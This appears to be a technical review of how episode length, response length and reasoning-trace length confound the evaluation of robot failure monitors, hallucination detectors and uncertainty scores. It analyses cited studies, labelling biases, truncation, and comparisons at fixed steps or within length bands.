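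The details of FIPER's alarms suggest that it does more than track elapsed time. It did worse than the timer on PushT because of false alarms. It caught 98% of failures, almost as many as the timer, but raised no alarm in only 44% of successes, compared with 94% for the timer. Li and colleagues also measured how many of FIPER's correct alarms came only after 95% of the calibration successes would have ended. The share was 21% on PushT, 22% on Sorting and 3% on Stacking, so most of its correct alarms on these tasks came too early to be explained by elapsed time. On PushChair the share was 70%, but that task had at most ten failures.

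The timer failed completely only on Stacking, even though rollout lengths there separate successes from failures almost perfectly. The selection procedure chose a threshold type that triggers an alarm only when a rollout outlasts the longest success in the calibration set. No test rollout lasted that long, so the timer never raised an alarm and scored 0.500. A single slow success in the calibration set can disable a timer in this way. In a separate calculation, a limit at the 95th percentile of the calibration successes, 91 steps, would have caught 99% of the failures on Stacking and raised false alarms in 3.5% of the successes. Whether a timer ties or loses therefore depends on how one sets its limit, and the timer's failure on Stacking does not show that the task is free of the length problem.

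### Sentinel and the other released rollouts

Sentinel, a robot monitoring system that Agia and colleagues published in 2024, combines STAC, which measures whether the robot's successive action plans agree where they overlap, with a vision-language model that judges from camera images whether the robot is making progress. In its main setting, STAC adds up its scores and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful calibration runs. Because the scores are added up, the total grows with time. Li and colleagues gave each step a score of 1, so that the total was the number of elapsed steps, and this timer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00. No version of STAC or of the vision-language monitor was reliably better than the timer on any of the sets they could score.

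The PushChair set in this collection comes from a real robot. All ten successes ended between steps 12 and 24, and all ten failures between steps 40 and 84. An alarm at any step from 25 to 39 would have separated them perfectly. The calibrated timer went off at step 24, one decision too early, so it raised two false alarms and scored 0.90. GPT-4o scored 0.95, catching nine failures and raising no false alarms. The 95% interval for its lead of 0.05 runs from −0.10 to 0.20, so 20 rollouts are too few to tell which is better. The other two vision-language models scored 0.85 and 0.70. All three models date from 2024, and current ones might well do better on the same images.

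To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues computed the length-only ceiling for 25 released sets of rollouts: five from FIPER, 17 from Sentinel and three from SAFE. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. The four exceptions were two sets from a simulated task called Cover, which had ceilings of 0.52 and 0.53, and SAFE's two real-robot sets, which had 0.50 and 0.62. In these sets, most or all of the successful rollouts also ran to the limit.

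The 21 sets are less varied than their number suggests. Thirteen are versions of PushT from Sentinel with different conditions, and the PushChair sets from FIPER and Sentinel may contain the same rollouts. Together, the sets cover only a handful of tasks from three research groups, though these include some of the field's main test cases. Elapsed time also worked well in RESCUE, a 2026 evaluation of robot alarms, where a plain step counter reached an AUROC of 1.000.

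Finding affected benchmarks requires the full distributions of rollout lengths. Checking only whether failures run to the limit would miss Stacking, where no failure reached the length of the longest rollout but failures still lasted longer than nearly all successes.

### An experiment on the stopping rule

The audits compare different tasks, robots and monitors, so the stopping rule is never the only difference. Li and colleagues isolated its effect using a simulated robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a published vision-language-action model that they did not train further. They fixed the analysis plan and sample size in advance, then recorded 816 new episodes on four tasks, with 316 successes and 500 failures.

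A timer used as a failure alarm was scored twice on the same episodes, with identical robot behaviour. In the first version, every episode of a task ran for the same number of steps, so the timer could not distinguish successes from failures, and its balanced accuracy was 0.500. In the second version, each successful episode was cut at the moment of success. The timer then caught every failure and raised false alarms in 7% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.965 (95% interval 0.946 to 0.981). The increase was between 0.43 and 0.47 on each of the four tasks.

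The result is less surprising than the size of the jump suggests, and Li and colleagues call it nearly fixed by construction. Every failure runs to the limit, and the timer's threshold is a high percentile of success lengths, so the timer must do well as long as successes usually end before the limit. The only empirical finding is that they do. The experiment is best read as showing that the proof describes real rollouts. It does not measure how much a learned monitor gains from the stopping rule or what camera images add to elapsed time, which the same researchers tested separately.

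### Taking points off for late alarms

A timer has to wait for most successes to finish, so it loses points under time-weighted accuracy, the FIPER paper's metric that penalizes late alarms. Each caught failure scores 1 minus the alarm time as a fraction of the maximum episode length. In the example with a ceiling of 0.95, an alarm at step 30 of 50 lowers the timer's score to (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, while a rule that never raises an alarm still gets 0.5.

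The correction changes the comparison with FIPER. The next table gives time-weighted accuracy for the calibrated timer, FIPER, and the best possible fixed alarm step, which one can find only from the test lengths.

| Task | Calibrated timer | FIPER | Best fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.520 |
| Stacking | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.646 |
| PushT | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Pretzel | 0.498 | 0.676 | 0.522 |
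| PushChair | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The calibrated timer was never significantly ahead of FIPER, and it was clearly behind on Stacking and Pretzel. Li and colleagues had listed this in advance as a possible outcome that would favour FIPER. The choice of metric can therefore reverse the result on PushT, from a large win for the timer to a small and uncertain lead for FIPER.

Time-weighted accuracy still does not rule out every length-based explanation, because a timer set to the best fixed step outscored FIPER on Stacking and PushT. The timer's score on Stacking is somewhat inflated, since the calculation assumed a maximum of 120 steps when the longest test rollout had 100, which makes late alarms look earlier. FIPER's scores are also inflated, because the published procedure uses test results to help choose its settings. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the test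 rollouts and measured on the other, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on Pretzel, nearly as much as its lead over the timer there.

Time-weighted accuracy also measures lateness from the start of the rollout rather than from the moment something goes wrong, so it cannot distinguish early detection from a lucky early guess. If a robot drops a cup at step 45 of 50, an immediate alarm earns a credit of only 0.1, while an alarm at step 5, before there was anything to detect, earns 0.9.

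How often a monitor can raise an alarm can matter as much as its input. On Sentinel's real-robot PushChair set, the timer's time-weighted accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4o's (0.757 versus 0.745), despite its lower balanced accuracy. But the timer could raise an alarm every four steps, while GPT-4o could do so at only two points per episode. When Li and colleagues restricted the timer to GPT-4o's decision times, its average alarm moved from step 24 to step 43 and its time-weighted accuracy fell to 0.643. Neither difference is statistically clear with 20 rollouts.

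A more direct measure is the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used this delay to compare a timer with MIND, its monitor of a robot model's internal features. MIND breaks the model's activations into features with tested names, such as "gripper closing next", and tracks which ones are on and for how long. The timer went off once an attempt had outlasted 95% of the successful ones. On three groups of simulated tasks with the OpenVLA model, the timer's median delays were 49, 148 and 69 steps, compared with 17, 28 and 25 for MIND. With another model, π0.5, the delay was 158 steps for the timer and 10 for MIND.

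This is better evidence for the monitor than its AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 on the OpenVLA tasks. Failed attempts there ran to the step limit, so a timer would probably have had a high AUROC too. The delays depend on how the start of a failure is defined. Ahmed and colleagues date it to the robot's last drop of the object or to the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. The second condition is itself a deadline for one stage of the task. But both delays are measured from the same point, so the gap of about 30 to 150 steps between the two alarms is hard to attribute to the definition.

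### Cutting rollouts to the length of the shortest

Truncation removes unequal exposure by discarding the extra steps. *SAFE* notes that because LIBERO, a widely used simulator, stops a rollout at success, a score equal to elapsed time would detect failures perfectly. For its main comparison, it therefore cuts all rollouts of each LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one. Its remaining tests, in another simulator and on a real robot, need no truncation because every rollout of a task lasts equally long whether it succeeds or fails.

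Learned monitors still beat chance under these conditions. On unseen simulated tasks, the better of SAFE's two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78. The best alternative, which uses distances between the model's internal features, averaged 0.74, and scores based on the model's token probabilities averaged 0.54 to 0.62. On the real robot, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. The paper attributes this weak result to the greater variety of the real tasks and their failures.

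In a re-audit of 500 LIBERO rollouts released with SAFE, all 202 failures ran to the 104-step limit and none of the 298 successes did, so a timer on the full rollouts had an AUROC of 1.00. Li and colleagues also tested two uncertainty scores that do not use step count, one based on the least probable token and the other on the highest token entropy. Truncating the rollouts lowered the AUROC of the first from 0.88 to 0.63 and that of the second from 0.81 to 0.54.

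Part of that drop could have occurred because truncation removed real warning signs that appear late. If so, comparing rollouts at a later point, still at equal lengths, should reverse some of the drop. But among rollouts still running at half the limit, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.58, barely higher than after truncation. Most of their apparent ability to detect failures on this set seems to have come from failed rollouts running longer. Without a length correction, both would have looked like good uncertainty methods.

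Truncation removes differences in length within a task, but they can return when evaluators pool several tasks. In the same 500 rollouts, a timer still had a pooled AUROC of 0.59 after truncation, because the tasks differ both in the length of their shortest rollout and in how often the robot fails. In one task the robot failed all 50 times, so every rollout ran to the time limit and truncation shortened none of them. Without that task, the timer scored 0.45. A rule based only on each task's failure rate in other episodes reached 0.84, well above either uncertainty score. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting results per task. They can also use equal numbers of successes and failures in each task, which makes the timer's pooled AUROC exactly 0.5.

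Truncation cuts every rollout to the length of the fastest success, and the monitor sees nothing after that point. On four of the five FIPER tasks, the shortest rollout is only 16% to 24% of the maximum length. The monitor then has to predict failures from the early part of each rollout, when many failures have not yet begun.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the monitor MIND on two tasks with a two-armed robot, scoring only the opening frames, where length alone has an AUROC of 0.50. In the first task, one arm has to press a bell, and all 24 failures ended short of it. MIND's AUROC was 0.72 (interval 0.63 to 0.81), so it used information that a timer does not have. In the second, both arms lift a pot, and 58 of the 91 failures came after the arms had grasped it, beyond the scored frames. MIND's AUROC there was 0.58 (interval 0.50 to 0.65). This low figure is weak evidence of how MIND would perform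 later in the lift, because the evaluation excluded the frames where most of the failures happened.

### Comparing only rollouts that are still running

In the other remedy, the evaluator picks a fixed step, discards every rollout that has ended by then, and checks whether the monitor raised an alarm before that step in the rest. This keeps more of each rollout but fewer rollouts. A timer raises an alarm either in all the remaining rollouts or in none, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5. The method resembles landmark analysis in medical statistics, which compares only patients who are still alive at a chosen time.

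In the invented table of ten attempts, truncation keeps all ten but cuts them to 12 steps, the length of the fastest success. A comparison at step 25 uses about twice as many steps, but only five attempts are still running by then, the two slowest of the six successes and three of the four failures.

Li and colleagues made this comparison at a quarter, a half and three quarters of each task's maximum length, and reported a result only if at least five successes and five failures remained. At the quarter point, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on Sorting and 0.601 on Stacking, both above chance but well below its full-rollout scores of 0.661 and 0.732. On PushT it scored 0.533 (interval 0.48 to 0.59), and it was not reliably above chance at the later points either. On Pretzel it scored 0.669, but the interval (0.49 to 0.84) includes chance. On Sentinel's simulated PushT sets, STAC scored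 between 0.49 and 0.63.

The monitors may still be useful despite these low scores, because the labels record how each rollout eventually ended. A robot that is doing fine at the quarter point but drops the object later counts as a failure that the monitor missed. On Sorting, FIPER's score rose from 0.547 at the quarter point to 0.634 at the halfway point, which is consistent with signs of failure appearing as the task goes on. The choice of step therefore affects what the comparison measures, and a single early comparison may understate how well a monitor detects late failures.

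The point in a rollout at which scores are compared can also change which method looks best. On Sorting, the timer ranked first of six scores on full rollouts, but 14 of the 15 pairwise orderings reversed at the quarter point. The reversal persisted when Li and colleagues used the same 397 rollouts for both rankings, so the loss of the other three rollouts did not cause it. When they compared only the five detectors, without the timer, the uncertainty was too large to establish a reversal. The result gives reason to distrust a ranking based on full rollouts alone, but it does not identify a better detector.

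The main drawback is the loss of cases, almost all of them successes. On Sorting, all 255 successes were still running at the quarter point but only 26 at the three-quarter point. On PushT, the number fell from 98 to 13, while all 198 failures remained. The successes left at later steps are unusually slow and may look more like failures than typical successes do, which makes the monitor's task harder. The problem is worst for small real-robot sets. At the quarter point, only two of the ten successful PushChair rollouts from Sentinel and four of the ten from FIPER were still running, so neither set produced a usable result. Truncation was the only remedy available for Sentinel's set.

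Where truncation and a fixed-step comparison are both possible, there is little evidence so far for preferring the fixed-step comparison. Li and colleagues tested this on Sorting by choosing a method on half the rollouts and measuring its balanced accuracy at the quarter point on the other half. Choosing by the quarter-point comparison gave a balanced accuracy 0.045 higher than choosing by full rollouts. But truncation led to the same choices and the same balanced accuracy, with an interval for the difference from −0.036 to 0.031.

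## Response length as a hallucination detector

Length may separate a language model's wrong answers from its right ones, much as elapsed time separates failed rollouts from successful ones. A hallucination is a fluent output that is factually wrong or has no support in the model's source material. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, a length rule can detect them without checking their content. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such rules with established detectors and concluded that length often performs as well as or better than they do. Its figures support a weaker claim, and part of the effect comes from how evaluators decide which answers are wrong.

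### Three question sets and two kinds of label

The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA (trivia) and 4,150 from SQuAD (reading comprehension). Each model gave one main answer per question, generated with little randomness, and ten additional answers, generated with more randomness, for the methods that measure disagreement. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only the question and an instruction to be brief. In the few-shot setting, it also contained five examples with answers of a word or two, such as "Paris". All lengths below exclude any reasoning a model writes before its answer.

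An evaluator must label each answer right or wrong before computing an AUROC. The researchers first did this with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and counted both incorrect answers and refusals as hallucinations.

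The two labels often differ. ROUGE labels 7.8% of Mistral's zero-shot answers on NQ-Open as correct, while the judge labels 39.0% as correct. The judge therefore labels as correct at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labels as hallucinations.

Three human annotators then checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Each label flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of ROUGE's flags were correct, compared with 74% of the judge's. The researchers picked cases where the two labels conflict, so these percentages do not describe ordinary answers. The labels must still have agreed on some of the 200, because if they had always disagreed, they could not each have flagged 96% of the wrong answers.

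### How close length comes

*The Illusion of Progress* tested three length scores: the length of the main answer, the mean length of the ten samples, and the standard deviation of their lengths. The next table compares them with three uncertainty methods: semantic entropy, perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens are on average), and Eigenscore (how widely the model's internal encodings of the samples spread). The figures are few-shot AUROCs computed with the judge's labels and averaged over the three datasets.

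| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Mean length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of main answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

On Mistral, mean length came second of all nine scores, 0.019 behind semantic entropy and clearly ahead of perplexity. On Llama, the spread of length did best of the three length scores, 0.033 behind perplexity. But the spread came last of the nine on Mistral, so nobody could have known in advance which length score to use.

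The results on individual datasets give length less support. Mean length beat semantic entropy in one of the six combinations of model and dataset (Mistral on SQuAD, with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.698) and tied in one (Llama on NQ-Open, 0.730 each). It lost the other four, by as much as 0.133 for Llama on TriviaQA. By a rough calculation, each AUROC on SQuAD has a sampling error of about 0.009, so the one win could easily be due to chance. In the zero-shot setting, no length score beat semantic entropy on any dataset. The claim that length can rival sophisticated detectors therefore holds for Eigenscore and perplexity on Mistral, but hardly for semantic entropy.

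Two of the length scores, mean length and spread, also need ten samples per question, as semantic entropy does, and save only the step of grouping the samples by meaning. The spread probably measures some disagreement as well, since ten samples that all read "Paris" have the same length, whereas ten different guesses usually don't. Only the length of the main answer needs no extra samples, and it was the weakest of the three scores on Llama.

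Refusals may also have improved length's score as a detector. In the few-shot setting, a correct answer is often one or two words long, while a refusal tends to be a full sentence. Llama's refusals make up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations on NQ-Open and on SQuAD. A length rule that flags them is detecting admissions of ignorance, which most people would not call hallucinations. Refusals explain little of the Mistral result, since they make up at most 7% of its hallucinations on any dataset.

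The researchers suggest two reasons why wrong answers might really be longer. A model may add context to keep an incorrect answer coherent, or an early mistake may lead it into further ones. They found the same pattern in HaluEval, another collection of hallucinated answers, but did not test either explanation.

### When the label penalizes long answers

Length looked far better with ROUGE labels because ROUGE penalizes extra words even if they are true. Let *a* be the number of words in the answer, *r* the number in the reference, and *m* the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. ROUGE-L precision is *m*/*a*, recall is *m*/*r*, and the usual F1 score combines them as 2*m*/(*a* + *r*). Extra words increase *a*, which lowers the score.

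In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answered in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it came out in 1813. Only one word matches the reference, so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and is labelled a hallucination even though it is correct. With a one-word reference, a five-word answer can score 0.33, but a six-word answer can score at most 0.29, so every answer of six words or more is labelled wrong, whatever it says. With a two-word reference, the longest answer that can pass is 11 words. Wrong answers can also pass. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is accepted.

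When references are short, the ROUGE label is therefore close to a threshold on response length, so a length score can predict the label well without predicting correctness. The next table shows the zero-shot averages under both labels.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
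| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mean length | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Length of main answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, the length of the main answer ranked first among the nine scores on both models. With the judge's labels for the same answers, it ranked sixth on Llama and fourth on Mistral. Its AUROC changed most for Mistral on NQ-Open, falling from 0.934 to 0.634.

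Uncertainty methods that correlate with response length also appear more accurate under the same labels. Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and it lost much of its apparent accuracy when the label changed. Semantic entropy, which correlates less strongly with length (0.44 and 0.63), lost less.

Perplexity on Mistral looks like an exception. It correlates negatively with length (−0.42), so it should do badly when the label penalizes long answers, yet its AUROC with ROUGE labels on NQ-Open was 0.852. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed a score's direction whenever that gave a higher AUROC. This would explain why none of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, even for scores close to chance. An operator could not choose the direction this way, because it requires the labels.

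The paper's most striking figure, a 45.9% drop in performance, also concerns perplexity on Mistral and NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That drop of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower score but 31% of the original one. Measured from chance, the loss is larger, because the margin above 0.5 shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding or removing any facts. The table shows the AUROC by number of repetitions.

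| Dataset | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

An evaluator who saw only the last column might credit the detector with a large improvement. Repeating the answers can produce that improvement in two ways. It pushes correct answers over the length at which ROUGE marks them wrong, and it widens the gap between short and long answers, since doubling turns 4 words into 8 but 20 into 40. The experiment does not separate these effects. The paper does not name the detector that produced the figures or give matching results with the judge's labels, so the table shows that length can inflate a ROUGE-based evaluation but not that using a judge avoids the problem.

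The few-shot examples reduced the problem by making answers shorter. With them, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% when scored by ROUGE but fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%, when scored by the judge. The model had apparently learned the expected format rather than more facts.

### A bias shared by the label and the score

All practical labels contain some errors, but only some of them distort a comparison. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) identifies which ones do. Let *A* be the true AUROC of an uncertainty score. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *q* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong.

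Assume first that the label's mistakes are unrelated to the score, once one knows whether the answer is truly right. Now draw one answer labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Both labels are accurate with probability *pq*, and the score then ranks the pair correctly with probability *A*. Both are mistaken with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the chance of agreeing with the labels is then 1 − *A*. Otherwise the two answers are both right or both wrong in reality, and the chance is one half. The measured AUROC, *Â*, is the sum:

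*Â* = *pqA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *A*) + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This simplifies to *Â* − ½ = (*p* + *q* − 1)(*A* − ½), so labeling errors shrink the gap between each score's AUROC and chance by the same factor. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, the factor is 0.7, and true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. The measured AUROCs are too low, but the ranking of the methods stays the same as long as *p* + *q* is greater than 1.

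The result changes if the label's mistakes depend on something that also affects the score. Suppose half the answers are right and half are long, with no relation between the two, and the label marks every wrong answer and every long right answer as wrong. All the answers labelled correct are then short, while two thirds of those labelled wrong are long. A length rule ranks a pair correctly in two thirds of cases and ties in the rest, so its measured AUROC is 0.83, although its true AUROC is 0.50. A detector that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 has a measured AUROC of only 0.67, because a third of the answers labelled wrong are really right. The length rule therefore appears to beat the detector, and a larger test set would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

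In general, the measured AUROC is too high if the labelling method tends to accept wrong answers with high-confidence scores and reject right answers with low-confidence scores. It is too low if the labelling errors follow the opposite pattern. This can happen even when neither the label nor the score is computed from the other, because a shared dependence on length is enough. Sequence probability depends on length by construction, and a probe could learn the dependence from length-biased labels. Strictly, the argument proves that each method's AUROC shifts by its own amount. Santilli and colleagues describe it as a proof that any shared bias skews rankings, but whether two methods swap places depends on the size of the shifts.

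Santilli and colleagues also found such swaps in practice when they tested eight uncertainty methods with four models and four question sets, varying only the label. Token and character counts were competitive when the label came from word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but both ranked last when language models judged the answers. The judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers, each rated by four people. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model judge for the label, after checking it against human raters. They warn that a judge may share other biases with an uncertainty score, for instance if the same model answers the question and marks the answer.

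Length performed worse in Santilli and colleagues' results than in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it stayed well above chance when a judge labeled the answers. The prompts may explain part of this difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single complete sentence, so right and wrong answers probably had similar lengths. When a prompt includes a few examples with one-word answers, a long answer is more unusual and may mean that the model is hedging or refusing.

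### Long reports on chest X-rays

Long answers can also be wrong more often because they contain more statements. If each statement in a medical report has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 5 statements contains an error 23% of the time and one with 40 statements 87% of the time, even though the model is equally reliable per statement in both. This effect corresponds to unequal exposure in robot rollouts, and it arises whenever a single error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

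Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, used this kind of label for chest X-rays. They showed 856 images to six AI systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked for a description of all findings, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations) for each image. A keyword search compared the 15,408 outputs with 12 diagnostic labels for each image and flagged any output that invented or omitted a finding. The search agreed well with the researchers' reading of 250 outputs (F1 of 0.959), so gross labelling errors are unlikely to be the main problem here.

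In Wang and Li's study, hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. The AUROC of length was 0.782 over all outputs, and a threshold of 745 characters caught 68.7% of hallucinations without flagging 89.3% of clean outputs. A logistic model with length as its only input reached 0.843. Adding the system's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of findings in the image raised this only to 0.858. Wang and Li concluded that length captures most of the predictable risk.

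The AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.782 are hard to reconcile. A logistic model with a single input normally ranks cases in the order of that input, or in exactly the reverse order, so the two should be nearly identical on the same outputs. Wang and Li do not explain the difference, but the model may have used a subset of the outputs, such as those with a readable confidence statement.

A more serious problem is that question type affects both length and the error rate. About 33% of the yes-or-no answers, which averaged 299 characters, contained a hallucination, compared with about 95% of the differential diagnoses, which averaged 1,876 characters. The published rates imply that a rule ranking cases only by question type, with yes-or-no questions as the safest and diagnoses as the riskiest, would have an AUROC of 0.84, about the same as the length-only model's. For the outputs of InternVL2, the system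 on which length did best, this rule would score 0.90, compared with 0.908 for length, so knowing the type of task is nearly enough, as it was with the pooled robot tasks.

Length did much worse within a single type of question. Its AUROC was 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449, slightly below chance, for yes-or-no questions. Length can't help much when all the answers are short, and a short answer may also be wrong because it omits a finding.

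The AUROC for differential diagnoses looks better at 0.789, but most of length's apparent success here could come from recognizing BiomedCLIP, one of six very different systems pooled in that figure. BiomedCLIP matches the image to a fixed list of findings instead of writing text. Its outputs average 128 characters on this question, while the other systems each average at least 1,399. It also produced about two thirds of the clean outputs for this question. A rule that flagged every output from the other five systems would have an AUROC of 0.77.

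Length could still be a useful warning in a hospital that uses one system for all three tasks, since the long outputs do contain more errors. But the staff already know which question they asked, so they need to know whether length separates good from bad answers to the same question by the same system, which the pooled AUROC does not measure.

### Comparing answers of similar length

An evaluator can test whether an uncertainty score adds information beyond length by sorting the answers into length bands and computing the AUROC within each. A length rule then scores close to 0.5, and exactly 0.5 if all the answers in a band are equally long. The method resembles comparing robot rollouts that are still running at the same step. The within-band AUROC does not measure the score's full practical value, because an operator may use length too.

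Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, which tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three models. They report no recurring dependence of the scores on length, but the length bands come from only one task, RAGTruth, because response lengths varied too little in the others. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked every passage in a model's response that its source text contradicted or did not support, and a response with one such passage counts as a hallucination.

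Longer responses contained hallucinations more often. For Llama-2-13B, the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 on this model, compared with 0.69 for the best of the 46 uncertainty scores. Word overlap cannot explain this result, because the labels come from people, but long responses also contain more statements, which may explain it. Within the five length bands, the average AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

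The performance of the uncertainty scores varied by model. On Mistral 7B, sequence probability had an overall AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for token count. It still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 within the bands, so it captured information that length did not. On the two Llama-2 models, the same score was near or below chance within the bands. Agnimo and colleagues are right that length does not explain all the scores, but their results include a clear case where a token count beat every alternative.

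Length did less well on their other tasks. On short factual questions, where a language model judged the answers, length had an AUROC of 0.64 for Mistral 7B and 0.61 for Llama-2-7B, while the best uncertainty scores reached 0.81 and 0.75. On long encyclopedic answers, length was at chance, with 0.50 and 0.48. The quality measure for these answers rewards both accuracy and the number of supported claims, so extra text can raise or lower the grade. Length might well have scored higher on the same answers if the label had marked an answer wrong for any single error.

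Tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent uses to book a flight or send a message, are the clearest counterexample to length as an explanation. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained a small add-on to a frozen language model to flag values the user never supplied, such as an invented travel date. On Qwen3-4B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a separate judge model trained on the same examples and 0.639 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did poorly because the model often invents the same plausible value every time, so its samples agree.

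The detector had a higher AUROC than the judge in all four length bands (0.955 to 0.980, against 0.894 to 0.968). In one band the difference was only 0.012, well within the uncertainty, and the longest tenth of the calls had too few cases (31) to tell the two apart. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did not test length as a detector, but its AUROC can be estimated from their table. The share of hallucinated calls rises from 45% in the shortest band to 70% in the longest, so a rule that used only the band would have an AUROC of about 0.59, far too low to account for the detector's 0.966.

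They did test another simple rule, which checks whether each value in the call appears word for word in the conversation. Its AUROC was 0.670, slightly above that of semantic entropy. On unfamiliar tools it reached 0.731, while semantic entropy fell to 0.460 and the trained detector scored 0.925. The rule works fairly well because users often state a value exactly as the tool needs it. It fails when the model copies a value from the wrong part of the conversation, and about half of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation.

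## Token counts, step counts and fixed schedules in reasoning models and agents

The answer lengths in hallucination tests leave out any reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reasoning models have had extra training to work through a problem in writing first, and this reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens. The trace can stop early if the model's first approach works, but if that approach leads to a contradiction, the model may go back, try something else and check the result again. The token count then reflects the model's effort, which tends to be greater on problems it gets wrong.

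### Trace length and stated confidence

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested token counts on six reasoning models derived from the Qwen2.5 family, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. The ten datasets included medical exam questions, trivia and general knowledge tests. The researchers compared token counts mainly with the model's stated confidence, which they asked for with three different prompts because the results depend on the wording.

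For every model, trace length had an average AUROC across datasets and prompts within 0.02 to 0.03 of the average for stated confidence. On OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 to 0.810 across the datasets. The probability of the whole output averaged 0.744, but computing it requires token probabilities.

Trace length and stated confidence perform almost equally well, but they are only loosely correlated, so each adds information to the other. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale and added them. For the 32B models, the sum outperformed both individual scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

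### Hard questions and wrong answers

A reasoning trace may be long only because the question is hard. Trace length would then help an operator decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to trust. To control for difficulty, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Within each difficulty level, trace length still predicted errors better than chance. But questions with the same rating may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2, so difficulty may still explain part of the remaining signal.

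Comparing several answers to the same question holds its difficulty constant. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. Trace length therefore contains information about the individual attempt. It is less clear how well length would work as a detector, because a few traces that repeat themselves up to the token limit could produce much of this difference.

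In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), by contrast, most models scored slightly better with longer traces, so a rule that flagged long traces would have tended to flag the better answers. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest.

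### Reasoning training or answer format

Devic and colleagues attribute the predictive value of trace length to reasoning training, since trace length was a poor predictor for the original Qwen2.5 models. One possible cause is that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for such training, divides the learning signal for each response by the response's length. It therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong.

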